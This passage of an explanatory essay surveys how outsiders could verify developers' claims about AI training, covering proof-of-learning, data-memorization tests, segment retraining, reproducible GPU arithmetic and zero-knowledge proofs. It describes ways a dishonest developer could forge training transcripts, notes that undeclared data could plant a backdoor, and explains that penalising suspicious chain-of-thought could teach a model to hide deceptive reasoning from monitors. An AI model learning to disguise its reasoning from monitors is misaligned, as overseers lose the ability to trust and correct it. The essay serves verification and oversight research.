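# Which Claims About an AI Training Process Can Be Verified in Principle

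## What a claim about training is, and what it takes to verify one

A company that trains a large AI model usually publishes some account of how it did so. The company may say how much computation the training took, what text went in, which behaviour it rewarded, and how it chose the version it released. Regulators, customers, competitors and foreign governments may want to rely on these statements, but few of them can look inside the company. Verification of AI training is the problem of how somebody who does not trust the developer could check its account. Work on this problem draws on cryptography, financial auditing and arms control.

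Testing the finished model does not remove the need to verify claims about its training. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) point out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that a developer can hide a model's capabilities from a tester who sees only its outputs, and that a tester who knows the training data knows better where to look. But the developer's report of that data may be false. Observing a data center from outside also helps little. Shavit (2023) notes in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that training a beneficial model and training a criminal one take the same hardware and differ at most in the code and the data.

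The term "verifiable claims", as used here, comes from Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), who define such claims in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* as "falsifiable statements for which evidence and arguments can be brought to bear" on how likely they are to be true. This standard is looser than formal verification, which seeks a mathematical proof, but it still excludes many claims. Among their examples of what developers say, an outsider could test a promise to follow data-usage rules that the developer has specified, but a promise to act in line with society's interests is too vague to test. They also concede in a footnote that some important claims cannot be verified at all.

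### How a developer makes a large model

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very long list of numbers, its weights or parameters. Before training, software fills the list with random values. A short number, the random seed, fixes those values, so anyone with the seed and the code can produce the same starting weights. Training then changes the weights in small steps. At each step the program takes a batch of text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), lets the model predict every next token, measures the error, and works out for each weight which direction of change would reduce that error. These directions together are the gradient, and the program moves all the weights a little way along it. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, write one step as

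$$(\theta_{i+1}, s_{i+1}) = f(\theta_i, s_i, d_i)$$

where θ stands for the weights, d for the batch, f for the update rule, and s for the optimizer state, the running averages that the rule carries from step to step. A training run applies f over and over from given starting weights. From time to time the developer saves a copy of the weights, a checkpoint. Much of the argument about verification comes down to this formula: whoever holds everything on the right-hand side can compute the left-hand side and compare.

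The first stage, pre-training, takes most of the computation. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta pre-trained its largest model, with 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens, using 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP (a FLOP is one floating-point operation, roughly one multiplication or addition). Fine-tuning then applies the same kind of step to a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as instructions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers. A grader, which may be a program, another model or a person, gives each answer a score, called the reward signal, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Many models now write out a chain of thought before they answer, and the developer decides whether the grader receives that text or only the answer.

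Meta's team avoided the more complex reinforcement learning methods as less stable and harder to scale. Later developers made these methods a regular stage of training. One of them, the Allen Institute for AI, published the whole history of a family of models in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), including the data, code, logs and intermediate checkpoints. The account of the 32-billion-parameter model shows how untidy training is even when it goes well. After the main pre-training run, the team started two parallel runs of 100 billion tokens each, merged the resulting weights, and evaluated before deciding on a checkpoint. For fine-tuning, they tried four learning rates side by side. They ran each later stage several times, because they cannot yet predict from theory which settings suit a given base model. After the first release, they continued their best reinforcement learning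 run for another 21 days. The history of a released model therefore has many branches, and the public normally sees only the end of one.

### Prover, verifier and the means of checking

The terms "prover" and "verifier" come from cryptography. The prover is the developer who makes a claim, and the verifier is the party who checks it without trusting the developer. Shavit assumes the prover is a "covert adversary", who would gain from breaking a rule but breaks it only if it can still appear compliant. Such a prover would appear to cooperate but might hand over misleading evidence.

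One way to check a claim about training is to use records. The prover keeps a training transcript, which contains the data in order, the code, the settings, the random seeds and the checkpoints. The verifier then repeats some or all of the steps and checks whether the results match the transcript. A commitment, which is a short published fingerprint of data or weights, makes a record harder to alter afterwards. Nobody can recover the documents from the fingerprint, but it will no longer match if the developer later swaps even one of them. A commitment does not show whether the developer ever trained on the data.

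Audits rely on people with access. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that independent third parties check developers' safety and security claims using non-public information, including training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. Cryptographic schemes aim to require less trust in people and documents. A zero-knowledge proof would convince the verifier that a computation took place as stated and reveal nothing more, and an attestation is a hardware-signed statement of which code the hardware ran. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists protection for whistleblowers alongside human-led audits, software and hardware. Whistleblowing, like auditing, depends on what people inside the company know and are willing to tell.

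Actual proposals combine these methods. In Liu and Sharma's scheme, the training software writes a signed chain of records containing fingerprints of the weights, the optimizer state and the batch at every step. A checking program replays randomly chosen steps during the run, and another program attests that nobody has tampered with the checking.

### What "in principle" means

We call a claim about training verifiable in principle if some procedure would let the verifier catch a dishonest developer with high probability, given unlimited cooperation and unlimited money but no trust. Unlimited cooperation means that the developer grants every request, including access to its weights, data, code, data centres and staff. Unlimited money means that the verifier can repeat the entire training run if necessary. No trust means that any file may be forged and any employee may lie, but we assume that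 nobody's computers, including the developer's, can break standard cryptography.

Choi and colleagues give the probabilistic part of this idea an exact form for claims about training data. Let D\* be the data that the developer really used and D the data it reports. A valid protocol has to satisfy two conditions:

$$\Pr[\text{accept} \mid D = D^*] \ge 1-\delta_1, \qquad \Pr[\text{reject} \mid D \ne D^*] \ge 1-\delta_2$$

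with both δ₁ and δ₂ far below one half, and with the right-hand condition holding against every forgery that is computationally feasible. The left-hand condition protects the honest developer. Without it the problem would be trivial, since a verifier who rejects every report catches every liar.

Allowing the verifier unlimited money removes a trade-off between how much computing power a check needs and which lies it can catch. The obvious check is to run the whole training again. Choi and colleagues reject this as routine practice because a government that relied on it would need as much computing power for audits as all developers together use for training. Checking only a small part of a run takes less computing power but will almost certainly miss a lie that concerns only a few documents.

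Even with an unlimited budget, a verifier cannot settle everything by repeating the training run. Hardware noise means that two runs of the same code rarely produce exactly the same weights, so the verifier has to accept a near match and decide how much difference to allow. A successful repeat also shows only that the transcript leads to the released weights, not that the developer actually followed it. In the crudest forgery that Choi and colleagues describe, the developer claims that training started from the final weights. More careful forgers choose starting weights close to the final ones, or make up batches whose gradients point towards them. A verifier could repeat such a transcript in full and find no errors in the arithmetic. The protocol therefore also has to restrict which transcripts are acceptable, for instance by making the developer set the random seed in a way it cannot manipulate.

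Far less can be verified today than could be verified in principle. Choi and colleagues describe their methods as heuristics, without a proof of robustness. Liu and Sharma report a slowdown of at most 1.19 times for a model of 2 billion parameters. That is small, but a model of 405 billion parameters is about two hundred times larger, and their practical version assumes that the trainer cannot forge, copy or modify the attesting software. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, rates cryptographic proofs of training as substantially harder than proofs of a single model output. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues distinguish four levels of assurance. Auditors could rule out material deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. For verification built into hardware, the UN board found expert estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions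 of dollars to impossible. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, are more hopeful about what states could eventually do, but note that many of the technologies have not yet been built or subjected to serious attempts to break them. Engineering could close gaps like these, but it could not make a claim verifiable if no procedure would work even under ideal conditions.

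### The forms a claim can take

Whether such a procedure exists depends heavily on the logical form of the claim, more than on its subject.

The easiest claim to check is that a particular computation happened. Suppose a developer claims that a thousand training steps on a given list of batches turned checkpoint A into checkpoint B. The transcript contains everything a verifier needs to repeat those steps and compare the result with B. If the two are far apart, the claim is false.

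A claim about a total is harder to verify. If the developer states how many operations training took, the verifier can confirm each step in the transcript and add up the operations. The sum gives a lower bound on the total. To establish an upper bound, she also needs to know that the developer left no steps out of the transcript.

That is already a claim of absence, namely that nothing else happened. One counterexample refutes such a claim, but confirming it requires searching everywhere a counterexample could be, so the difficulty depends on how much there is to search. Checking that a document is not among the batches in the transcript takes a finite search, and Liu and Sharma's scheme supports queries of this sort. The claim "We trained no other model" covers every chip that the developer owned, rented or borrowed. Baker and colleagues accordingly separate verifying declared uses of computing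 power from showing that no undeclared uses exist, and they divide the latter into hidden work in known data centres and work in hidden data centres. Shavit proposes to establish absence partly by verifying what did happen. The prover shows which runs took place, and inspectors check that these account for the traces left on a sample of chips, which works to the extent that someone can count the chips.

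Verifying a claim about what caused a result requires comparing training runs, so a record of a single run is not enough. Meta's researchers tested the effect of including practice questions from GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, in the last stretch of pre-training. The score of an 8-billion-parameter model rose by 24.0%, while the gain for the 405-billion-parameter model was negligible. To learn this, they had to compare training with and without the questions at both sizes. Ettinger and colleagues cite work in which spurious rewards raised test scores as much as correct ones did, because the test questions had slipped into earlier training data. A developer who credited its reward signal for the improvement would have been wrong, even if its training log was entirely accurate. Many causal claims can still be verified in principle, because a verifier with unlimited money could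 pay for the comparison runs, but only once the developer has specified what to vary and what to hold fixed.

Finally, a developer may give a reason for a decision, such as "we released this checkpoint because it was the safest." If internal scores show that the checkpoint came last on safety, that is strong evidence against the claim. If it came first on both safety and coding, the scores fit either motive equally well, and repeating the training run will not show which one the developer had. Minutes and e-mails help somewhat, but people who expect an audit can write minutes with the auditors in mind.

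This lopsidedness, in which evidence could sink a claim but could never establish it, is not confined to motives. A standard approximation, which *UberWeb* (2026) uses to compare open models, puts training compute at six operations per parameter per token. For the Llama figures this gives

$$6 \times (4.05 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.56 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.8 \times 10^{25}$$

which matches what Meta reported. Had a developer declared the same size and the same number of tokens but only 10²⁵ FLOP, anyone with a calculator could have objected. Agreement, on the other hand, is cheap. A developer that really trained on 20 trillion tokens would have spent about 4.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It could report 15.6 trillion tokens and 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the published numbers would fit together just as well.

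### An invented developer and its four claims

Take an invented developer that has borrowed Meta's figures for its newest model, added a reinforcement learning stage, and published four claims:

1. The compute claim: the model has 405 billion parameters, and the developer trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.
2. The data claim: the developer removed documents on dangerous pathogens from the training data.
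3. The reward claim: no reward signal ever depended on the chain of thought.
4. The selection claim: the developer trained no other candidate for release.

The developer wants to use these in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Regulators of nuclear power and aviation have long asked for such documents. The underlying method ties each claim to its evidence through an explicit argument, and Brundage and colleagues recommended it as a model for AI in 2020.

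The compute claim would support an argument that the model is unlikely to be much more capable than others of similar scale that outsiders have already tested. Total compute comes first in Shavit's list of properties that a verifier could determine by monitoring training, because it has proved a useful indicator of capability. A verifier can check the number of parameters by inspecting the finished model. The tokens and the FLOP are totals, so they have the ceiling problem. Even confirming a ceiling would not be enough, since, as Baker and colleagues remark, showing that a model stayed under some number of operations does not show that the number was the right one to worry about.

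If the developer claims to have removed documents about making biological weapons from the training data, it could argue that the model cannot help anyone make one because it never learned how. But "removed" means only that a filter ran over a collection of documents and discarded some. The argument also requires that no such document got past the filter or entered at a later stage, and that the model lacks the knowledge because the documents were missing. A verifier might fully confirm what the filter did and still have made little progress on the other two points.

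The reward claim matters if the developer monitors the model's chain of thought for signs of deception after release. If the grader had penalised suspicious reasoning during training, the model might have learned to write harmless-looking reasoning without changing its behaviour, which would make the monitoring much less useful. Because of the word "ever", the claim covers every grader in every stage that led to the released weights, including stages the developer considers too minor to mention.

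The selection claim matters because a developer who trains many candidates can release one that passed a safety test by chance. Suppose the test wrongly passes an unsafe model 5% of the time. If the developer trains twenty unsafe candidates, and the test's errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. To make the selection claim, the developer must assert that no other candidates were trained anywhere in its computing, which requires a definition of "candidate". Ettinger and colleagues used four learning rates and merged runs, so they could not have made the claim if every branch counts as a candidate. Until the developer defines the word, a verifier who finds a second set of weights on a disk cannot tell whether they refute the claim.

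## The case for checking a run by repeating parts of it

All four of the invented developer's claims concern a computation, and anyone with the inputs can repeat a computation. A faithful transcript amounts to a long list of small calculations and their answers. If the starting weights are legitimate and every listed calculation gives the listed answer, the final weights follow from the listed training. A developer who wants to lie must therefore include a false entry or find a different list of correct calculations that leads to the same weights. If a scheme makes such a list too hard to find, the developer must include a false entry, and the verifier needs to find only one to expose the lie. She can pick entries at random after the developer has handed over the list, so the developer cannot know in advance which ones she will check.

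Developers would have little to change, because they already save checkpoints during large runs and the verifier can repeat the steps with ordinary training code. Several auditors who distrust one another can examine the same transcript.

### From ownership disputes to arms control

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed the method for two commercial problems. A company whose model has been stolen may need to show that it trained the model, and a company that spreads its training over hired machines needs to know that they did the work. The prover saves a checkpoint every k steps and records the settings, the examples in each batch and a fingerprint of those examples. The verifier first checks where the starting weights came from. She then repeats the k steps between pairs of neighbouring checkpoints and accepts a pair if her result is close enough to the recorded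 one. To save computation, she picks the pairs with the largest weight changes in each pass over the data, because a forger's shortcuts tend to change the weights more than honest updates do.

An experiment by Jia and colleagues gave the reason for working in short segments. They trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier, for 78,000 steps and then repeated the run with the same starting weights and batches. Small hardware differences built up until the repeat ended about 96% as far from the original as an independently trained model would be. When they restarted from the recorded weights at every step, the largest error was about 0.1% of the distance between independently trained models. A verifier who works in segments can therefore set a tolerance well above the noise and well below the gap between unrelated models.

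Jia and colleagues wanted to stop cheaters who do less work than honest training requires. Other researchers soon produced forged transcripts that passed the early checks. Shavit considered a stronger opponent, a developer who ran the real training, knows the true transcript, and might pay double the cost of the run to hide a violation.

He also listed what a verifier could learn by monitoring training. The list includes total compute, properties of the data, such as whether the text contains code for cyberattacks, and training settings, such as the fraction of steps that used reinforcement learning. The verifier could also measure the resulting model on agreed benchmarks, even after fine-tuning it for the task. Rules could combine these, for example by capping the benchmark score of any model that had more than a given amount of reinforcement learning on code.

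An inspector could read or compute all of this from an authentic transcript, so the list is useful only to the extent that she can recognise one. Shavit left that problem open but made some suggestions. The developer could commit to its data and settings before the run. Every run could start from pseudorandom weights generated from a short seed, so that nobody could pass off the last part of a long run as a complete short one. Inspectors could keep some of their tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does. In his wider plan, the transcripts must also account for weight snapshots that the chips log.

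Later in 2023, Choi and colleagues addressed the data part of the problem, which they called proof-of-training-data. Their protocol is still the clearest worked example of the approach. Since then, researchers have worked mainly on repeating steps exactly and choosing which ones to repeat.

### How the check works

The developer begins by handing over the transcript. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a design for auditing companies that fine-tune models for clients, stresses that a usable checkpoint must contain more than the weights. The verifier also needs the optimizer's running averages, the state of the random number generator, and the run's position in both the schedule of settings and the data. If any of these is missing, her repeated steps can drift from the original even when the developer was honest.

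Next comes the random seed, which Choi and colleagues make the developer compute from the dataset:

$$s = H\big(H(d_1) \circ H(d_2) \circ \dots \circ H(d_a) \circ s_{rand}\big)$$

Here H is the hash function that computes the fingerprints, the d's are the documents, and ∘ means joining end to end. The last term is a random number the developer chooses, so that they can run several experiments on the same data. The seed determines both the starting weights and the order in which training goes through the documents. The documents at the end of that order stay out of training, and the verifier later uses them for comparison.

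This ties the data to the run. Suppose the developer finishes training and then deletes a document it wants to hide from the dataset it reports. The deletion changes the dataset's fingerprint and therefore the seed, which produces different starting weights and an unrelated data order. The saved checkpoints then no longer match the reported dataset. The developer also can't write documents designed to push the weights in a chosen direction, because it has to fix every document before it knows what the weights will be when the model trains on it.

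Choi and colleagues argue only informally that nobody could search through random seeds for one that leads to the desired final weights. A neural network behaves the same if its internal units change places, so training can end at any of an enormous number of equivalent sets of weights, and training from a random start is unlikely to end near any particular one. The argument holds only if these sets lie far apart. It fails for simple linear models, because their training ends near the same weights from any start.

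For segment retraining, let W with index i − 1 and W with index i be two neighbouring reported checkpoints, and let Ŵ be the verifier's own result after repeating the steps between them. The segment passes if

$$\frac{\lVert \hat W_i - W_i \rVert}{\tfrac12\big(\lVert \hat W_i - W_{i-1}\rVert + \lVert W_i - W_{i-1}\rVert\big)} < \varepsilon$$

The numerator measures how far the verifier's result is from the reported one, and the denominator measures how far the weights moved during the segment. If the weights moved 10 units and the two results are half a unit apart, the ratio is 0.05. The verifier chooses the tolerance ε by repeating an honest segment several times and measuring how much the results vary. If ε is too small, she will accuse honest developers, and if it is too large, she will let small false reports pass.

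Because retraining is expensive, Choi and colleagues add a cheaper test that a verifier can run on every segment. It relies on the tendency of a model to do slightly better on text it has just seen than on comparable text it has never seen. They define the memorization of a document d by a model with weights W as

$$M(d, W) = \mathbb{E}_{d' \in D_v}\big[L(d', W)\big] - L(d, W)$$

where L is the prediction error, or loss, and D with index v is the set of held-out documents. If the model's average loss on held-out text is 3.2 and its loss on d is 3.0, then M is 0.2. The verifier computes M at the checkpoint before a segment and at the checkpoint after it. If the developer really trained on the segment's documents at that point, M should jump between the two, and on average it should be highest at the checkpoint right after the segment.

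The size of the jump can also be used to check the order of the data. If a segment's documents were a random selection, about half of them would show a jump larger than the median for the whole dataset. A result of 70 or more out of 100 would happen by chance less than one time in 10,000.

The other check puts an upper bound on the share of documents the developer left out. The verifier finds the jump size that a tenth of the held-out documents fall below. Documents that the developer claimed to use but skipped should fall below it about as often, while documents it did use rarely should. So if 4% of a segment's documents fall below that size, the developer skipped at most about 40% of the segment. The verifier can use a high bound only to decide where to retrain.

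### The GPT-2 experiment

Choi and colleagues tried these tests mainly on the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. They trained it for 18,000 steps on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which gave 18 segments. They then took the role of a dishonest developer trying to pass the tests.

In one simulation, the transcript switched to a different training run after the ninth checkpoint. The weights jumped abruptly at the switch, and the later checkpoints showed no memorization of data from the earlier segments. In another simulation, the reported checkpoints after the fifth were mixtures of two real checkpoints and were not produced by training. The loss curve looked smooth, but the memorization pattern was absent, which was detectable from a 1% sample of the data. When the developer skipped some of the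 data it claimed to have used, the upper bound distinguished honest segments from segments with as little as 5% of their data missing. The bound worked less well on Pythia-70M, a smaller model, where it was loose even for honest segments.

Added data was harder to find. The researchers added undeclared text to a single segment, either 50% more of the same kind of web text or 5% more in code from GitHub. The memorization test did not detect the addition, because a verifier cannot measure the model's memory of documents she doesn't know about. But the extra training moved the weights unusually far, which made the segment suspicious, and retraining it confirmed the mismatch. Choi and colleagues concede that a modest amount of data, added in only a few segments, would go undetected. They therefore do not claim to detect copyright violations or the few documents needed to plant a backdoor, a hidden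 trigger for unwanted behaviour.

This limitation matters for safety claims. The test that needs little compute works best against a developer who overstates its training, for instance by claiming safety training that never took place. The invented developer's claim about pathogens is that certain documents were absent from its training data. If that claim is false, the developer trained on more than it declared, and the verifier depends on retraining to catch the lie.

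The new tests take about 1.3% as much compute as the original training. A verifier who samples 1% of the data has to compute four sets of losses: two on each segment's documents (before and after training on that segment), one on held-out documents, and one on documents from the whole dataset. Computing a loss takes about a third as much compute as training on the same text, and 4 × 0.01 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.013. This excludes retraining, which adds another 5.6% for each segment the verifier retrains, since there are only 18 segments.

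### How many segments to repeat

Suppose a fraction q of the segments is false and the verifier retrains n segments chosen at random. If retraining always exposes a false segment, the chance that she misses every one is

$$(1-q)^n$$

| Share of segments that are false | Miss all with 20 retrainings | With 60 | With 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36% | 5% | under 0.001% |
| 1% | 82% | 55% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 94% | 74% |

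If 5% of the segments are false, a verifier who retrains 60 segments at random has about a 5% chance of missing all the false ones. That chance is about the same whether the run has 1,000 segments or a million, so the check takes a smaller share of the work as the number of segments grows. This is the best argument for sampling. But if only one segment in a run of 1,000 is false, a verifier who retrains 60 will miss it about 94% of the time, and she would have to retrain 950 to catch it with 95% probability.

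Xia and colleagues note that a false segment does not cause errors in the segments after it, because every later step can be a correct calculation from an altered starting point. A verifier who repeats only those later steps will find nothing wrong.

If the invented developer divides its 15.6 trillion training tokens into 1,000 segments, each contains 15.6 billion tokens. Retraining 60 segments would take about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to the 2.6 × 10²⁴ that Shavit lists for the whole training of PaLM, a large Google model from 2022. The developer would also have to store 1,000 checkpoints. Each contains the model's 405 billion weights and two running averages for each weight, which take up 4.9 terabytes at four bytes per number. The total is about 5 petabytes, which a large company could afford to store.

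Xia and colleagues tried to make the sampling more efficient. In their design, the provider records every step and seals the whole record with a fingerprint. Only then does a public source of random numbers determine which steps the auditor will repeat. For a record of N steps with k false ones, of which the auditor repeats s different steps, the chance of discovery is

$$1 - \binom{N-k}{s} \Big/ \binom{N}{s}$$

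If the auditor repeats 10 of 200 steps at random, she has a 5% chance of finding a single false step and a 41% chance of finding at least one of ten. To improve these odds, she repeats more of the steps where the reported loss or the size of the weight change is unusual, and picks the rest at random from the remaining steps.

This works for some kinds of cheating. In tests on a model of 7 billion parameters, the group of unusual steps contained 9 of 15 steps with an altered learning rate (the setting for how far each update moves the weights), but only 1 of 15 skipped updates. On a smaller model, the guided audit took 49% and 67% less time than uniform sampling in two cases of altered learning rates, but 38% more when skipped updates stayed out of the unusual group. The researchers worked out how many steps to check by using the locations of the false steps, which a real auditor would not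 know. The provider also writes the figures that guide the auditor, and can smooth them.

A verifier with unlimited money could retrain all 1,000 segments and still miss a few extra documents, because they may change the weights by less than two honest repeats normally differ from each other. To detect such small additions, she needs a way to repeat the calculation exactly.

### Why two GPUs disagree, and how to make them agree

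Developers train AI models on GPUs, chips that do thousands of calculations at once. Like other computers, GPUs keep only a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of additions can affect the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100 both times and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds to 101.

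A GPU splits long sums among thousands of threads, and different types of GPU split them differently. Delays in fetching data from memory can also change the order of operations (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024, *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*). Each change in order affects only the last digits of a result, but later steps build on the difference. Machine-learning software usually offers a deterministic mode, which can make one type of GPU repeat its own results but does not make two types agree. When Jia and colleagues used such a mode, the error over a full run of their smaller classifier fell from 96% to 57% of the distance between unrelated models, but the error for their larger classifier, ResNet-50, did not fall.

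Srivastava and colleagues solve the problem by having the trainer share its rounding decisions. The trainer and auditor both calculate with 64-bit numbers and round to 32 bits after each layer of the model. Their 64-bit results differ slightly but usually round to the same 32-bit number. Occasionally a value is so close to the midpoint between two 32-bit numbers that one machine rounds up and the other rounds down, and the runs diverge from then on. To prevent this, the trainer logs which way it rounded values near a midpoint, and the auditor follows the log wherever her machine would have rounded the other way.

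This method produced identical weights on three types of NVIDIA GPU, both when training ResNet-50 and when fine-tuning GPT-2. The auditor had to correct only about 20 to 25 values per step. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. Storage is a bigger obstacle. The GPT-2 log took at least 18 megabytes per 512-token step, or about 35 kilobytes per token. At that rate, a log for 15.6 trillion tokens would fill roughly 550 petabytes, even if the model were no larger than GPT-2. The method also gives a dishonest trainer a little freedom to choose how to round the doubtful values. Srivastava and colleagues think the trainer could not plant an arbitrary backdoor this way, because every available choice still comes from the agreed data and settings, but they leave a full analysis to future work.

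Exact agreement also makes disputes easier to settle. Nearly equal weights have entirely different fingerprints, so fingerprints can't show whether two results are approximately equal. But if the weights should match exactly, the two sides can compare fingerprints alone. When the final fingerprints differ, they compare the ones from the middle of the run, then from the middle of whichever half contains the first disagreement, and so on. With 1,000 checkpoints, they need about ten comparisons to find the segment where the runs first differ. A judge with little computing power can then repeat that segment to see who was wrong.

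Another approach is to fix the arithmetic. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) describe a language model of 1.6 billion parameters that their company, Gensyn, trained with software that performs every sum in a prescribed order on every type of chip. The software also standardizes smaller details that vary between chips, such as whether to round once or twice when multiplying and adding, and whether to treat extremely small numbers as zero. It computes each random number from the seed and a position, so the result does not depend on how many processors share the work, and it keeps the order of the data the same for any cluster size. The fixed order of sums slows the computation somewhat, but an auditor can repeat a step from a large cluster on a single ordinary machine and expect every bit to match.

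Gensyn released the data, the code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps, and a tool for repeating any step of pre-training on NVIDIA GPUs, ordinary processors or Apple chips. One such machine could not feasibly repeat the whole run, so Donaghy and colleagues want many volunteers to certify individual steps until every step is covered. This still repeats the whole run, but divides the work among many people. If the volunteers do cover every step, they avoid the risk that a sample misses an altered one. The results must also match exactly, with no tolerance for small differences, and a single undeclared document in a batch would almost certainly change some bits of the result.

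The largest models in these experiments are far smaller than the invented developer's. Xia and colleagues repeated 2,100 fine-tuning steps bit for bit on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, but they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Exactly repeating pre-training at 405 billion parameters would be a much larger undertaking. Nothing obvious rules it out in principle, since addition in a fixed order gives the same answer at any scale, but developers may object that fixing the order slows training.

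### Reinforcement learning and trade secrets

The protocol of Choi and colleagues does not cover reinforcement learning, because the developer has to derive the seed from a fingerprint of the complete dataset before training, when the model has not yet written the answers it will be trained on. If new data arrives in batches, the developer can compute a fresh seed for each batch, but each batch has to be large enough that nobody could try every possible order.

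Exact repetition might offer a way around this. If the arithmetic is fully reproducible, the weights, prompts and random seed determine the model's answers. The developer could then commit to the prompts and seed in advance, and the verifier could generate the same answers herself. She would also have to rerun the grader, which is possible if it is a program or another model, but a human grader may score the same answer differently on another day. Donaghy and colleagues' system supports audits of pre-training only, so this approach remains an idea for the reward claim.

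The verifier also needs access to what she is repeating. Choi and colleagues assume that the developer will give her the training data, weights and code, and that she will keep them secure. Gensyn avoided the issue by publishing everything, which a company that makes its money from its models is unlikely to do. Shavit proposes a trusted cluster, a set of machines that both sides have checked and that has no connection to the outside world. The developer first gives the verifier only fingerprints of the transcript. Later it loads the transcript itself into the cluster, where software confirms that the fingerprints match, repeats the chosen segments, and reports only whether they passed.

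Such a cluster needs hardware that can reproduce the original training, which may be hard to obtain if the developer designs its own chips. Choi and colleagues suggest letting the developer do more of the work. The verifier picks a segment, and the developer retrains it on its own machines, saving checkpoints at shorter intervals. The verifier then picks one of the shorter segments, and they repeat the process until a segment is short enough for the verifier to retrain. This allows a smaller cluster, but someone still has to process the developer's secret data and weights on machines that both parties trust.

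## The case for cryptographic proof, of the run or of the finished model

A zero-knowledge proof of training would remove the need for such shared machines. The developer would publish fingerprints of its dataset, starting weights and final weights, and a proof that a declared procedure produces the final weights from the starting ones. Anyone outside the company could check the proof without access to the dataset or weights themselves.

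If f is again the update rule, and each c is a published fingerprint, the proof asserts that the developer knows a dataset D and a series of weights θ for which

$$H(D)=c_D,\quad H(\theta_0)=c_0,\quad H(\theta_T)=c_T,\quad (\theta_{i+1},s_{i+1})=f(\theta_i,s_i,d_i)\ \text{ for every step } i$$

Only the fingerprints are public. A developer that doesn't know such data and weights has practically no chance of producing a proof that the verifier accepts.

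A proof is "zero-knowledge" if somebody who knows only the public fingerprints could write a fake exchange between prover and verifier that nobody can tell from a real one with any feasible amount of computing. The faker can choose the verifier's questions to suit the answers, which a real prover cannot do. Since the verifier could have written the fake herself, she learns nothing about the secrets from a real exchange except that the statement is true.

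### Why checking can take less work than computing

Most of the arithmetic in training consists of multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Suppose the developer claims that A times B equals C, and each grid has n rows and n columns. Doing the multiplication again takes about n³ small multiplications. With a shortcut called Freivalds' algorithm, the verifier instead picks a random column of numbers r and tests whether

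$$A(Br) = Cr$$

This test takes about 3n² multiplications. For n = 16,384, the width of Meta's 405-billion-parameter model, that is more than 5,000 times fewer than computing the matrix product directly. If all the arithmetic uses whole numbers modulo a prime p, a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/p, so a single test with a prime near two billion is almost conclusive. Proof systems rely on similar random tests, applied to fingerprinted values that the verifier never sees.

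The shortcut needs exact arithmetic, but GPUs round their results. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang explain in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026) that the two sides of the test add numbers in different orders and so round differently, which would make an honest developer fail. Earlier proof systems avoid this problem by converting the model to whole numbers, but then they prove a slightly different computation from the one the GPUs performed. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues accept that difference for a single model reply but not for training, where the purpose is to establish which operations the GPUs carried out.

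### What proofs of training have cost

According to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the first practical protocols, which Garg and colleagues published in 2023, handled only logistic regression, a simple statistical model. The model Garg and colleagues used had about a thousand parameters, and generating the proof took ten minutes, after an hour of preparing the commitment.

Kaizen, a system Abbaszadeh and colleagues presented in 2024, covers neural network training, including the backward pass, which computes the gradient. According to Liang and colleagues, it takes 882 seconds, or about 15 minutes, to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image classifier with 10.1 million parameters. Checking a proof takes only 0.13 seconds. But at 882 seconds per step, proving a run of 100,000 steps would take 2.8 years, for a model 40,000 times smaller than the invented developer's.

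Proofs for larger models have been narrower. VeriLoRA takes about 250 seconds to prove one fine-tuning step on a 13-billion-parameter model, but the step changes only the small set of added weights that LoRA trains. For training in general, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate by Baker and colleagues that a proof would cost about 500,000 times as much as the training and would also reveal the model's architecture. At that ratio, proving a $100 million training run would cost $50 trillion.

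### A proposal to prove random parts of the run

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that these drawbacks are specific to one way of building proofs, which converts the computation to whole numbers and then proves all of it. In their own design, the developer fingerprints the entire run but proves only parts that an auditor picks at random. They start with the pre-training of dense models, in which every part of the model processes every token.

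Before training, the developer writes a specification of one training step, covering the layers, number formats, random seed and order of the data. It keeps the specification private and publishes

$$h = H\big(H(\text{specification}) \,\|\, M(D) \,\|\, M(\theta_0)\big)$$

where ∥ means joining end to end, and M is a Merkle root, a fingerprint that the developer builds up in layers. It fingerprints the items one by one, then the fingerprints in pairs, then the results in pairs, until a single one remains. To show that one item belongs to the set, it needs only the fingerprints along the path from that item to the top, about 30 of them for a billion items.

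As a first test, the auditor picks random documents from the committed dataset, and the developer proves that it ran one full training step on them from the committed starting weights. This links the published fingerprint to a computation that the developer's machines can perform.

During the run, the GPUs fingerprint six intermediate results in every layer at every step. For a 126-layer model such as Meta's, that makes 756 fingerprints per step. The developer publishes them in a chain where each link depends on the one before, so nobody can later change a link without breaking those after it.

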